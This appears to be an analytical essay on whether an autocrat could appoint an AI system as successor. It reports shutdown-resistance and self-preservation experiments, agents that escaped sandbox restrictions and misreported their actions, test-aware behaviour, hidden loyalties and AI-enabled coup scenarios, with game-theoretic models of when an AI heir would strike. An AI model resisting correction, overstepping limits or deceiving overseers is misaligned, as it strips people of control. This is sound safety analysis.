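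Unforeseen events make this worse. A standing order to pay every general gives no guidance when the treasury is empty, and an order never to negotiate with a neighbour may be disastrous once the neighbour has new weapons. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime might one day store a detailed emulation of a human brain and consult it about hard cases. Nobody can make such an emulation. Even a perfect one would have no experience of the world since the ruler's brain was copied, and the ruler himself might have changed his mind if he had lived through those years.

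There is a trade-off between rigid rules and judgement. A standing-orders system is easier for the elite to predict, but it will eventually meet a case for which its rules are useless or absurd. A sovereign agent can handle that case, but the generals cannot know beforehand what it will decide, and it may decide that it no longer needs them. They may therefore find it less reassuring even though it is more capable.

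The ruler also could not keep one system unchanged forever, because foreign rivals would keep improving theirs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar difficulty, in which the United States tries to guarantee to other countries that its AI will not help override their sovereignty. A guarantee about one system does little good if that system can help build a successor without the guarantee. Each generation would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same commitment. The paper notes that AI behaviour is already hard to steer reliably, and that making it persist across many generations would presumably be harder.

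Small risks add up over repeated replacements. If each replacement had a 95 percent chance of keeping the ruler's aims intact, the aims would have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, chance of surviving 20 replacements. At 99 percent per replacement, the chance would be about 82 percent. With a new system every two years, 20 replacements would cover 40 years, roughly one long reign. The calculation assumes that nobody notices and repairs a failure. The stored original might help engineers do so, but they could no longer check whether the aims had survived just by comparing files, because the new system would be different by design.

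*Demonstrating Restraint* also points out that researchers generally consider the ability to modify an AI system's goals necessary for preventing accidents, and that locking the goals in means suppressing that ability. A ruler would have to choose between a system that nobody can correct and one that somebody else can alter after he dies.

An AI successor would need electricity, buildings, replacement chips and people to make repairs. Few countries make advanced chips, so a foreign government could shorten the AI's reign by refusing to sell them. Keeping copies in several cities would protect against a fire but not against an embargo or a strike by the technicians. The people who operate the system could also become a new elite.

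*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they will be unable to punish it or keep it aligned with their values as it develops. Automation would also leave them with more unemployed and disaffected citizens. The two works disagree about whether a regime will be able to set an AI system's aims and verify that they haven't changed. If it can, AI followers should be more loyal than human ones. Otherwise, the ruler loses even the crude control he has over a human heir, who can at least be made to fear execution.

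### What AI agents can do in 2026

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, have improved quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half of the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of a few minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, gives a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be a good deal higher, and companies have released stronger models since.

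Sixteen hours is two working days, and the heir's job lasts for decades. A 50 percent success rate is also far too low. If a government depended on five such tasks in a row and couldn't retry any of them, all five would succeed about 3 percent of the time. An heir who made one critical decision a day would need to be right about 99.97 percent of the time to have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a serious error for a year. No human ruler meets that standard either, but human rulers have colleagues who notice and sometimes correct their mistakes.

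Today's AI agents still need help from people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An AI heir that needed as much help would leave many of its decisions to its staff. Some agents have also exceeded their instructions, which would be more alarming in a head of state than incompetence.

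These measurements are little evidence of how well an AI could rule, because METR's tasks are mostly technical and have a clear test of success. A ruler has to judge whether a general is lying and whether a concession will calm a crowd or encourage it. A system could be excellent at software and poor at these judgments, or the reverse. Nobody has published a test of whether soldiers would obey an AI against their own commander, and taking power would depend on that more than on any skill METR measures.

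A ruler planning for an AI successor would depend on the systems available when he dies. In METR's figures from January 2026, the time horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at around four months. Neither pace is certain to continue, and the ability to complete longer tasks does not guarantee the reliability that an heir needs. A ruler of 50 could wait to see whether the systems improve, but one of 85 would have to appoint something close to a present-day system, and his generals would know how often it needs help.

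## Whether an AI heir would itself be a rival

An AI system good enough to rule could still be a danger to the man who appointed it. The case for thinking it harmless rests on three premises:

1. It has no wish to rule.
2. It does not age, so it can wait for as long as the ruler lives.
3. The ruler can keep it inactive, correct it or replace it whenever he likes.

Any one of these would protect him if it held completely, because a coup needs both a motive and the means. No AI heir exists to test them on, so the evidence comes from theory and from experiments on AI systems that do office work and programming. Here, an AI system "wants" something if it tends to choose actions that bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

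### Why a system without ambition might still seek control

A human heir may want the throne for its wealth and glory, and engineers could presumably build an AI heir that values neither. But the AI would need some aim to do anything after the ruler's death, and control is useful for almost any aim. Suppose a ruler trains his AI heir to continue his land reform. The reform would be at risk if he replaced the heir with a system that might abandon it, or if he himself started giving land back in his eighties. The heir could protect the reform by blocking its own replacement or by taking over early, even though it doesn't value ruling.

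AI researchers call this instrumental convergence because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the point to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that most goals give a machine a reason to preserve itself. It also cites Stuart Russell's version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument generalizes too quickly from one goal to all of a system's goals. A system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying in operation can serve one while harming another. Without knowing the goals and their weights, nobody can say that the system will probably resist shutdown. An heir that cared about the ruler's consent as much as about his land reform might well leave him alone. Thorstad adds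 that his opponents fear catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, which would frustrate most goals a system might have. This is less reassuring for an autocrat, because his removal would frustrate very few goals other than his own.

The ruler needs a system that accepts correction, a property researchers call corrigibility. In a 2015 definition that Thorstad quotes, a corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower test, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adopts much the same one. The system must shut down when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, must not prevent or cause the mechanism's activation, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

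The condition about not causing a shutdown matters because an heir that welcomed dismissal might misgovern a province to bring it about, or switch itself off on the night the ruler died. Thornley proved that, under his assumptions, only a system indifferent between staying on and shutting down will leave the switch alone. A system that expects better results from staying on will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and one that expects better results from shutting down will reliably try to cause it.

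The theorem assumes that the system does not mind tampering with the switch as such. Thorstad thinks this leaves out what happens when a person gives an order. His dog would rather eat something disgusting in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI heir might likewise want to remain heir but still prefer to obey an order dismissing it. Thorstad argues that even imperfectly trained systems are unlikely to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. But a ruler's order to stand down is a much more ordinary instruction, and he could lose his throne if the heir doesn't reliably obey such instructions.

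Indifference also makes an agent less effective. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs of a game in which they collect coins. Thorstad describes a version in which pressing a button extends the run from two moves to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while the indifferent agent chooses between the two lengths at random. The more coins the longer run offers, the more the indifferent agent misses. An heir built this way would be safe for the ruler, but it would make little effort to stay in power after his death. He wants a system that is indifferent to losing its position while he lives but resists every attempt to remove it once he dies. Its engineers would have to make it change at a moment it had never experienced.

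### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. *U* may be negative, and the robot does not know its value. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, and its incentive to leave the decision to her is

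Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

E is the average according to the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead. The first term is the expected result of waiting. The second is the expected result of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. If the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot useful information and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it.

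In an invented example, an AI heir is deciding whether to dismiss a general. The heir thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the dismissal would benefit the ruler by 10 and a 40 percent chance that it would harm him by 10. Acting without asking the ruler is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking a ruler who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because he would stop a harmful dismissal. If he judges wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is still better than acting without asking as long as *e* is below 40 percent.

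| Heir's confidence that the dismissal is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an infallible ruler | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the heir defers only while it thinks the ruler is less likely than itself to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. An AI heir might see a ruler with dementia in much the same way. As the ruler aged, the heir would have less reason to defer, because his judgment would be worse and it would be more confident about what he wanted, having decades of his decisions to learn from. The human heir in *Last step to the throne*, by contrast, has less reason to rebel as the ruler nears death.

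The result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. If it has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. An AI heir trained on the ruler's archive has such a source. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among several ways the result can fail. Another is that the system starts with mistaken beliefs about how rational the human is.

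Later work has made the game more general without removing these exceptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's ability to reason is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. A ruler therefore can't secure obedience just by explaining his wishes more exactly, since an heir that was sure of them would have less reason to consult him. But too much uncertainty makes a system ineffective. A head of state has many possible actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of effectiveness grows with the number of actions open to the robot.

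Training might produce deference without any of this reasoning. *The Veto Variable* reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility a stable disposition. Experiments would be needed to show whether it does.

### Whether current AI systems accept correction

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserted an order to stop at various points, and observed how seven current models responded. The models could check whether the order carried a trusted operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 percent of orders, depending on the set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in every set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 percent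 in one.

Some agents carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine, explaining, for example, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. An AI heir's task would never be finished, so a similar tendency would always give it a reason to continue.

The models failed much more often when they could not check a signature. On one set of tasks, Fable 5's failure rate rose from zero to 23 percent and Qwen's rose to 47.5 percent. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop orders in files that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false orders, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. An AI heir would have to avoid both errors, because ignoring the ruler's order amounts to rebellion and obeying a forged one would let any conspirator depose the heir with a message. A signature helps with both, provided only the ruler can use the key.

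These trials began only after an order arrived, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would count as fully compliant. Courtiers have long kept their posts this way, and an AI heir could do the same by telling the ruler what he wanted to hear.

An earlier experiment, which Thorstad discusses, shows how much a model's resistance to shutdown depends on the wording of its instructions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An explicit instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour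 in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions seem to explain much of the original result. Those models are also old by now, and the newer results from Biyani and colleagues are a better guide.

Giving up a post is a bigger step than stopping a task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to compare a current system with a slightly better replacement, once in the role of each, and counted how often a model recommended the system it was playing both times. Thirteen models did so in more than 40 percent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. When playing the current system, the models mentioned drawbacks of switching that they dismissed when playing the replacement.

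A model in the role of incumbent may just be arguing the incumbent's case, so a high rate is weak evidence that it would resist a real replacement. A low rate is not entirely reassuring either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real test results for named models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any challenger, including some that scored worse. A ruler would learn very little by asking such an heir whether to replace it.

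*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether AI agents break rules when doing so would help them finish a job. Each of seven realistic tasks had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade, such as disabling a shutdown control or taking credits from another team's budget. Ten models used the shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. A ruler who appoints an AI as his successor and then dismisses it creates a similar situation, because he leaves it no permitted way to succeed him.

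The best current models nearly always stop when ordered to, if they can verify the order, at least in routine, low-stakes work. Some others do not, and a ruler cut off from the leading American systems might have to use one of them.

### An heir that can wait forever

Unlike a human heir, an ageless system loses nothing by waiting, so its discount factor is 1. The example of the waiting heir from Zhou's game is easy to rerun on that assumption. The heir again has a 0.5 chance of winning a coup and a 0.8 chance of inheriting when the ruler dies, and the ruler has a 10 percent chance of dying each year. Let *q* be the risk, in each year that he survives, that he replaces the heir. If *P* is the chance that an heir who waits will eventually take power,

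P = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × P

and therefore

P = 0.08 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

| Yearly risk of replacement | Chance of power by waiting | Chance of power by striking | Heir's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Wait |
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.50 | Wait |
| 6.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.50 | Strike |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.50 | Strike |

If the ruler never replaces his heir, an heir who is patient enough will not rebel. *Last step to the throne* contains a more general version of this result. Once an heir no longer risks dismissal, the level of power at which rebellion becomes worthwhile for him rises without limit as his discount factor approaches 1.

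Once replacement is possible, patience protects the ruler much less. The human heir with a discount factor of 0.95 rebels when the yearly risk of replacement reaches about 4.7 percent, and the ageless AI heir rebels at about 6.7 percent, so perfect patience raises the threshold by only two percentage points. Institutional protection also still matters, because if the generals do not accept the AI as the lawful successor, its chance of inheriting falls to 0.5 and any risk of replacement makes a coup the better choice.

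The strength of the heir's ambition doesn't affect which option is better for it in this example. If power is worth *R* and losing the position is worth −*b*, each option is worth its chance of success times (*R* + *b*), minus *b*, so the option with the higher chance of success is better however large or small *R* is. Making the system less ambitious therefore doesn't help unless engineers remove its preference for power altogether or give it another reason not to strike.

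Such a reason could be quite weak. Suppose the throne is worth 10 and losing the position is a loss of 5, as before, but the heir also counts defying the ruler as a loss of 1.2. It will now accept a replacement risk of 10 percent a year. For it to accept a risk of 50 percent, it would have to count defiance as a loss of about 5.3. This somewhat supports Thorstad's view that a system need not be perfectly obedient to be safe, as long as the ruler does not threaten it too often.

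But a ruler who wants a competent heir will replace it often. If he installs a better system every two years, the heir's yearly risk of being replaced is roughly 50 percent, even if he never suspects it of disloyalty. The only complete remedy is an heir that is indifferent to which system takes over. It would then lose nothing by being replaced, and waiting would again give it a 0.8 chance of the result it wanted.

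Migliarini and colleagues found a partial version of this attitude in two versions of a Qwen model, which became less biased but remained far from indifferent when told that their replacement was a fine-tuned version of themselves. The first version's bias fell from 76.6 to 67.9 percent. The second, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 33.2 to 16.7 percent, although its results varied a good deal between runs.

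### Sealed in a vault or connected to the state

Chinese emperors sealed the names of their heirs in a box. A ruler could go further and seal the AI heir itself in a vault, switched off until his death. Its aims and patience would then be irrelevant while he lived.

But a sealed system would struggle to take over. It would immediately need access to the army's communications and the treasury's payment systems, and a reliable list of who commanded each garrison. If the ruler had sealed it ten years earlier, it would have no information about the generals he had promoted since. It would depend on whoever updated it, and an ambitious general could seize the capital before the update was finished.

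The ruler could instead connect the system in advance, so that by the time he died it was already running the payroll and passing orders to the garrisons. It would then be ready to succeed him, but it would also have the means to take power early. In Li and colleagues' model, the ruler's advantage from being in office can stop a strong heir from rebelling. That advantage consists largely of people who would obey him rather than his heir. If his orders reach those people only through the heir's network, he may have little advantage left.

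As a compromise, the ruler might let the system read all his information but give it no power to command until he dies. It would get to know the generals, but it could still influence him by choosing what to report about them. The arrangement also needs a signal that he has died, such as a doctor's certificate or his failure to enter a weekly code. If he were unconscious after an operation, he might miss the deadline, and the AI would take over while he was still alive. An AI that could tamper with the signal could also take power without killing him, by making it falsely show that he had died.

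Connecting the system also weakens the ruler's power to correct it. Once an AI runs the army's payroll, switching it off stops the soldiers' pay. He could keep an older system in reserve, but he would have to maintain both and rely on the older one to take over without mistakes. Without such a reserve, he might be unable to dismiss the heir even if it never resisted.

### A handover that nobody can rehearse

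Whatever arrangement he chooses, the ruler needs to know what his heir will do after he dies, but he can only observe what it does before then. Human heirs pose the same problem, as Nazarbayev discovered with Tokayev during his own lifetime. An AI is easier to check in one respect, because engineers can run copies of it through thousands of simulated successions. If a copy behaved well in 100 independent rehearsals, they could be 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in no more than about 3 percent of similar rehearsals.

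That is useful only if the real succession looks like the rehearsals to the AI. A system that recognises a test may behave differently outside one. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each recording came from a test. For standard programming tasks, the average was above 0.9 even before the stop order appeared. For recordings of real developers at work, it was 0.43 before the order and 0.79 afterwards. These scores are only the judges' estimates, and the judges also gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of recordings from real use. The scores do not show that the tested models noticed anything or changed their behaviour.

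Migliarini and colleagues have more direct evidence. When they added the words "This is an evaluation" to the instructions, the bias of their reasoning model fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, while the other version of the model hardly changed. The reasoning model's results were noisy, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but it suggests that a system can look better in a test than it really is if it recognises the test.

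A convincing rehearsal would require the ruler to stage his own death and give the AI real control over his troops. If the AI then refused to hand back power, he would discover its disloyalty only after losing his throne. If he told his generals about the rehearsal, the AI might detect it from their messages, but if he didn't, one of them might start a coup.

Researchers disagree about how far good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Thorstad describes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training places no constraint on a system's values in situations it has never met. Under that assumption, they can construct new situations in which most of the values the system might have learned would lead it to avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, since a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an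 albino one. He is probably right that a ruler could learn something from rehearsals.

But the ruler's death would differ from other unfamiliar situations because it would remove a reason for the AI to defer. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because a living person's decision is evidence of what she wants, and a dead ruler makes no decisions. One AI heir might follow the ruler's programme because he can correct it, and another because it has adopted the programme as its own, but the two would behave identically while he lived.

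### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

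The same model had become less likely to give up when a task was hard. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An AI heir would face an extreme form of this trade-off. It would have to stop at every boundary the ruler set while he was alive, then overcome any opposition on the day he died.

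Other OpenAI systems have gone beyond the limits set for them. Mint reports that on 20 September a research model meant to work offline got past its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and other work with its most capable models. Digital Trends describes a larger incident earlier in the year, in which agents left a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has also disclosed cases in which agents accessed government websites in ways that researchers said they should not have, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

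In none of these reports did an agent seek lasting power for itself. Where the reports include a reason, the agents overstepped their limits while trying to complete their assigned tasks. The first premise is therefore insufficient, since a lack of ambition did not keep the agents within bounds. The reports do not include the rate at which agents respect their limits, so they cannot show how likely an AI heir would be to rebel. They also come from a company that was monitoring its systems and chose to disclose what it found. An autocrat's engineers might watch less carefully, or be afraid to report a fault in his chosen heir.

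The inaccurate accounts may worry a ruler more than the unauthorised actions. He can correct only what he knows about, and much of what he knows would come from the system itself. The delay of two and a half hours on 20 September also matters, because that is a long time during a coup.

OpenAI stopped the training run and withheld the new model, so people could still correct these systems. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the public did not yet depend on it. A ruler who found the same faults in an AI heir that was already paying his army would have to find another way to pay the soldiers before he could shelve the heir.

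## Whether the people who control the AI become the rivals

Even if an AI heir never rebelled, the ruler would still depend on the people who built, housed, guarded and repaired it. Any of them might use it to take power. Here, a controller is anyone who can alter, activate, copy or switch off the AI heir while the ruler is alive.

### Who would control an AI heir

Most controllers would have either the crown prince's motive or his means, but not both.

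| Controller | Power over the AI heir | Possible motive | Means of removing the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Can alter its aims, at the start or in an update | A system that obeyed them could give them the state | Few, unless the AI already commands troops |
| Data-centre operators | Can switch it off or copy it | Money, or fear of whoever seems likely to win | Can help someone else's coup |
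| Security chiefs | Guard the building and the keys, and could activate it early | Power, or fear of dismissal | Armed men and access to the ruler |
| Foreign supplier | Can alter it before delivery or withhold chips and updates | A friendlier ruler | Money, intelligence and local allies |

A single developer can change what a widely used AI system does. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. The company said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. Users noticed within hours because the answers were odd. A developer who wanted the AI heir to favour him would not need it to behave any differently until the ruler died.

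Data-centre operators would make poor usurpers, but they could help someone else seize power. In a coup, a general might pay them to switch off a system that was passing the ruler's orders to the garrisons. He might also want a copy of the system so that he could privately ask it how it would respond if he seized the capital, while the ruler would have no similar way to predict what the general would do.

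Security chiefs most resemble the old crown prince because they already have armed followers and can get close to the ruler, but they often lack any claim to succeed him. In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung Hee dead at a private dinner. Soldiers arrested Kim within hours, and the general who investigated the murder, Chun Doo-hwan, seized control of the army in December. Kim had no way to make other officials obey him after the killing. A security chief who controlled an AI heir might be able to command obedience through it, if the army accepted the AI as the lawful successor and did not know who was directing it.

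A foreign supplier can't take the throne, and one on good terms with the ruler may want him to live a long time. But it could use the system it sells for its own purposes. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. The agencies rigged many of the machines so they could read the buyers' messages, and some governments used them for decades. An AI system would be harder to inspect than a cipher machine, and the ruler would trust it with far more.

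### When a developer gains from the ruler's death

A developer who secretly makes the AI heir obey him becomes a kind of heir himself. He gains nothing while the system is idle, but he will control the next government if the ruler dies and the AI takes over before anyone finds the alteration. Like a crown prince, he therefore has a motive to hasten the ruler's death.

The earlier example of the ageless AI heir can be adapted to him. The ruler again has a 10 percent chance of dying each year, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of taking over when he does. Let *d* be the risk, in each year that the ruler survives, that an inspector finds the alteration. A patient developer who waits has a chance of eventually taking power of

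P = 0.08 / (0.1 + 0.9d)

If he arranges the ruler's death at once, and has a probability *k* of doing so without exposing himself, his chance is 0.8*k*. Assuming the punishment for a failed murder is the same as for the alteration, he gains from a murder plot whenever 0.8*k* is greater than *P*.

| Yearly risk of discovery | Chance of power by waiting | Murder pays if its chance of success exceeds |
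|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.42 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 18% |

Frequent inspections should deter developers who have not yet tampered with the system. But they give anyone who has already done so a reason to act sooner, much as the threat of dismissal pushes a loyal crown prince towards rebellion. The ruler therefore does best to appoint inspectors before anyone writes the first version. If he announces them ten years later, he may alarm a developer he previously had no reason to worry about.

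The developer's advantage also depends on the AI being idle while the ruler is alive. If it already runs the payroll and passes on military orders, the developer can use it against the ruler without waiting for the ruler to die.

### Loyal engineers and good ones

A ruler who can't evaluate the AI has to trust someone who can. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this dependence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A vizier was a chief minister in many Islamic states, but in the model the term means any close subordinate whose betrayal could bring the dictator down.

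The dictator chooses how competent a vizier to hire. An enemy may then try to buy the vizier's help in a plot. The vizier, who has no special affection for either side, decides whether to accept. A competent vizier is better informed, so he can judge more accurately which plotters are likely to win.

Suppose a vizier gains 10 by joining a successful plot and loses 15 by joining a failed one. With his help, half of all plots have a 90 percent chance of success and the other half have a 10 percent chance. An incompetent vizier can't tell which are which, so he gives every plot a 50 percent chance. Joining is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 to him, and he always refuses. A competent vizier recognises the plots with a 90 percent chance. Joining one of those is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, so he joins them and refuses the rest.

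Both men in this example want the same things and face the same punishments, but only the competent one is a traitor, because the incompetent one doesn't know when treason would benefit him.

Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak and vulnerable ones, choose mediocre but loyal subordinates over competent ones. Paying a talented vizier more does not fully solve the problem, because the vizier has to trust the dictator to keep his promises, and the dictator can punish a vizier who plots against him only if the plot fails. The dictator also can't credibly promise leniency to a failed plotter, since he will want the plotter dead.

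In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin calls the theory a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for exact estimates and forecasts. The model also treats competence mostly as knowledge that helps a traitor. But a ruler could safely employ a subordinate whose talent, such as building dams, has no bearing on plots.

An AI heir's chief engineer needs much the same knowledge to find a hidden alteration as he would need to make one, and that knowledge also lets him judge how likely an inspector is to catch him. A mediocre chief engineer would be afraid to tamper because he couldn't judge the risk, but he would miss tampering by a clever deputy or a foreign supplier. The AI itself could also mislead him more easily.

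An AI heir is attractive because it might be both loyal and competent, which human viziers rarely are if the model is right. But the ruler can't confirm that the AI is both without a competent human to check it, and choosing that person involves the same trade-off between loyalty and competence.

Rulers who most want an AI heir may be especially bad at choosing the person who controls it. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin examine how repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but gives him more to fear if he falls, so he puts even more weight on loyalty. An ageing dictator with many victims might therefore give the country's most technically demanding project to a man he chose for his obedience.

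A good engineer may also have little to fear from a change of ruler. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. The subordinate's outside options are what he could do without the dictator. An AI engineer could have good outside options, because any new government would need someone who understood the system.

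Soldiers can have a similar reason to stand aside. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear competent armies less because they might stage a coup than because they often survive a change of regime intact, and so may see no reason to save the ruler from an uprising. A competent army is reliably loyal only when the rebels threaten to destroy the whole elite. If the same is true of engineers, a ruler might prefer ones his enemies would certainly kill, such as members of his own hated clan. They would be loyal while he was healthy, but as he weakened, they would have a strong reason to make sure the AI protected them after his death, whatever he had told it to do.

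### An AI loyal to one person

In the past, someone who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of many people, because soldiers could refuse to fire and officials could refuse to sign orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a person would need to control only those systems to seize power. Davidson also discusses the argument in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

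The report is mainly about how a head of state or the leaders of an AI company might seize power in a democracy. It identifies three dangers, and each takes a different form under an autocrat:

1. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to an institution or the law. An autocrat would want exactly this for himself. But a system designed to obey a single person without question will obey whoever convinces it, or reprograms it to believe, that he is that person.
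2. AI systems could have hidden loyalties, meaning that they appear to serve their official master while secretly serving someone else. This is the altered AI heir. The report adds that systems which help to build later systems could pass the loyalty on, so a ruler might replace his heir several times without getting rid of it.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A ruler's own laboratory might have a better model than the palace does, for months at a time, and could use it to plan against him.

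The report's remedies include rules that prevent AI systems from helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. These remedies suit a country where the law binds the head of government. An autocrat could have the AI refuse to help anyone but him, but he could hardly want it to refuse all unlawful orders, because many of his own would be unlawful. If he rewrites the law to make his orders lawful, the AI will also obey the next person who can rewrite it.

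A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily have humans keep it under control at the same time. This would make it much easier for a system with aims of its own to take power for itself. A developer who tampers with an AI heir has the same problem. He can't rehearse the ruler's death any better than the ruler can, and the AI may not give him control of the country afterwards.

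This ought to discourage careful plotters, but those who overestimate their control would tend to go ahead anyway, and the ruler would lose his throne whether or not they stayed in control. The whole argument also depends on how much of the state AI can run. Where soldiers and officials still do most of the work, a developer whose system is secretly loyal to him needs human allies like any other plotter, and each of them might inform on him.

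### What Tiberius saw from Capri

Someone who controls what a ruler sees can gain power over him, even without an army of machines. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari illustrates this with the Roman emperor Tiberius and Sejanus, who commanded the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's household troops. After Tiberius moved from Rome to the island of Capri, Sejanus controlled who could reach him and much of what he heard, and in Harari's account this made Sejanus the real centre of power.

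Harari uses the story to warn about AI. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He argues that a dictator who adopts AI gains a subordinate he has no chance of controlling. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that dictatorships are much more vulnerable to manipulation by AI than democracies are. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, while in a dictatorship it may only need to manipulate one man.

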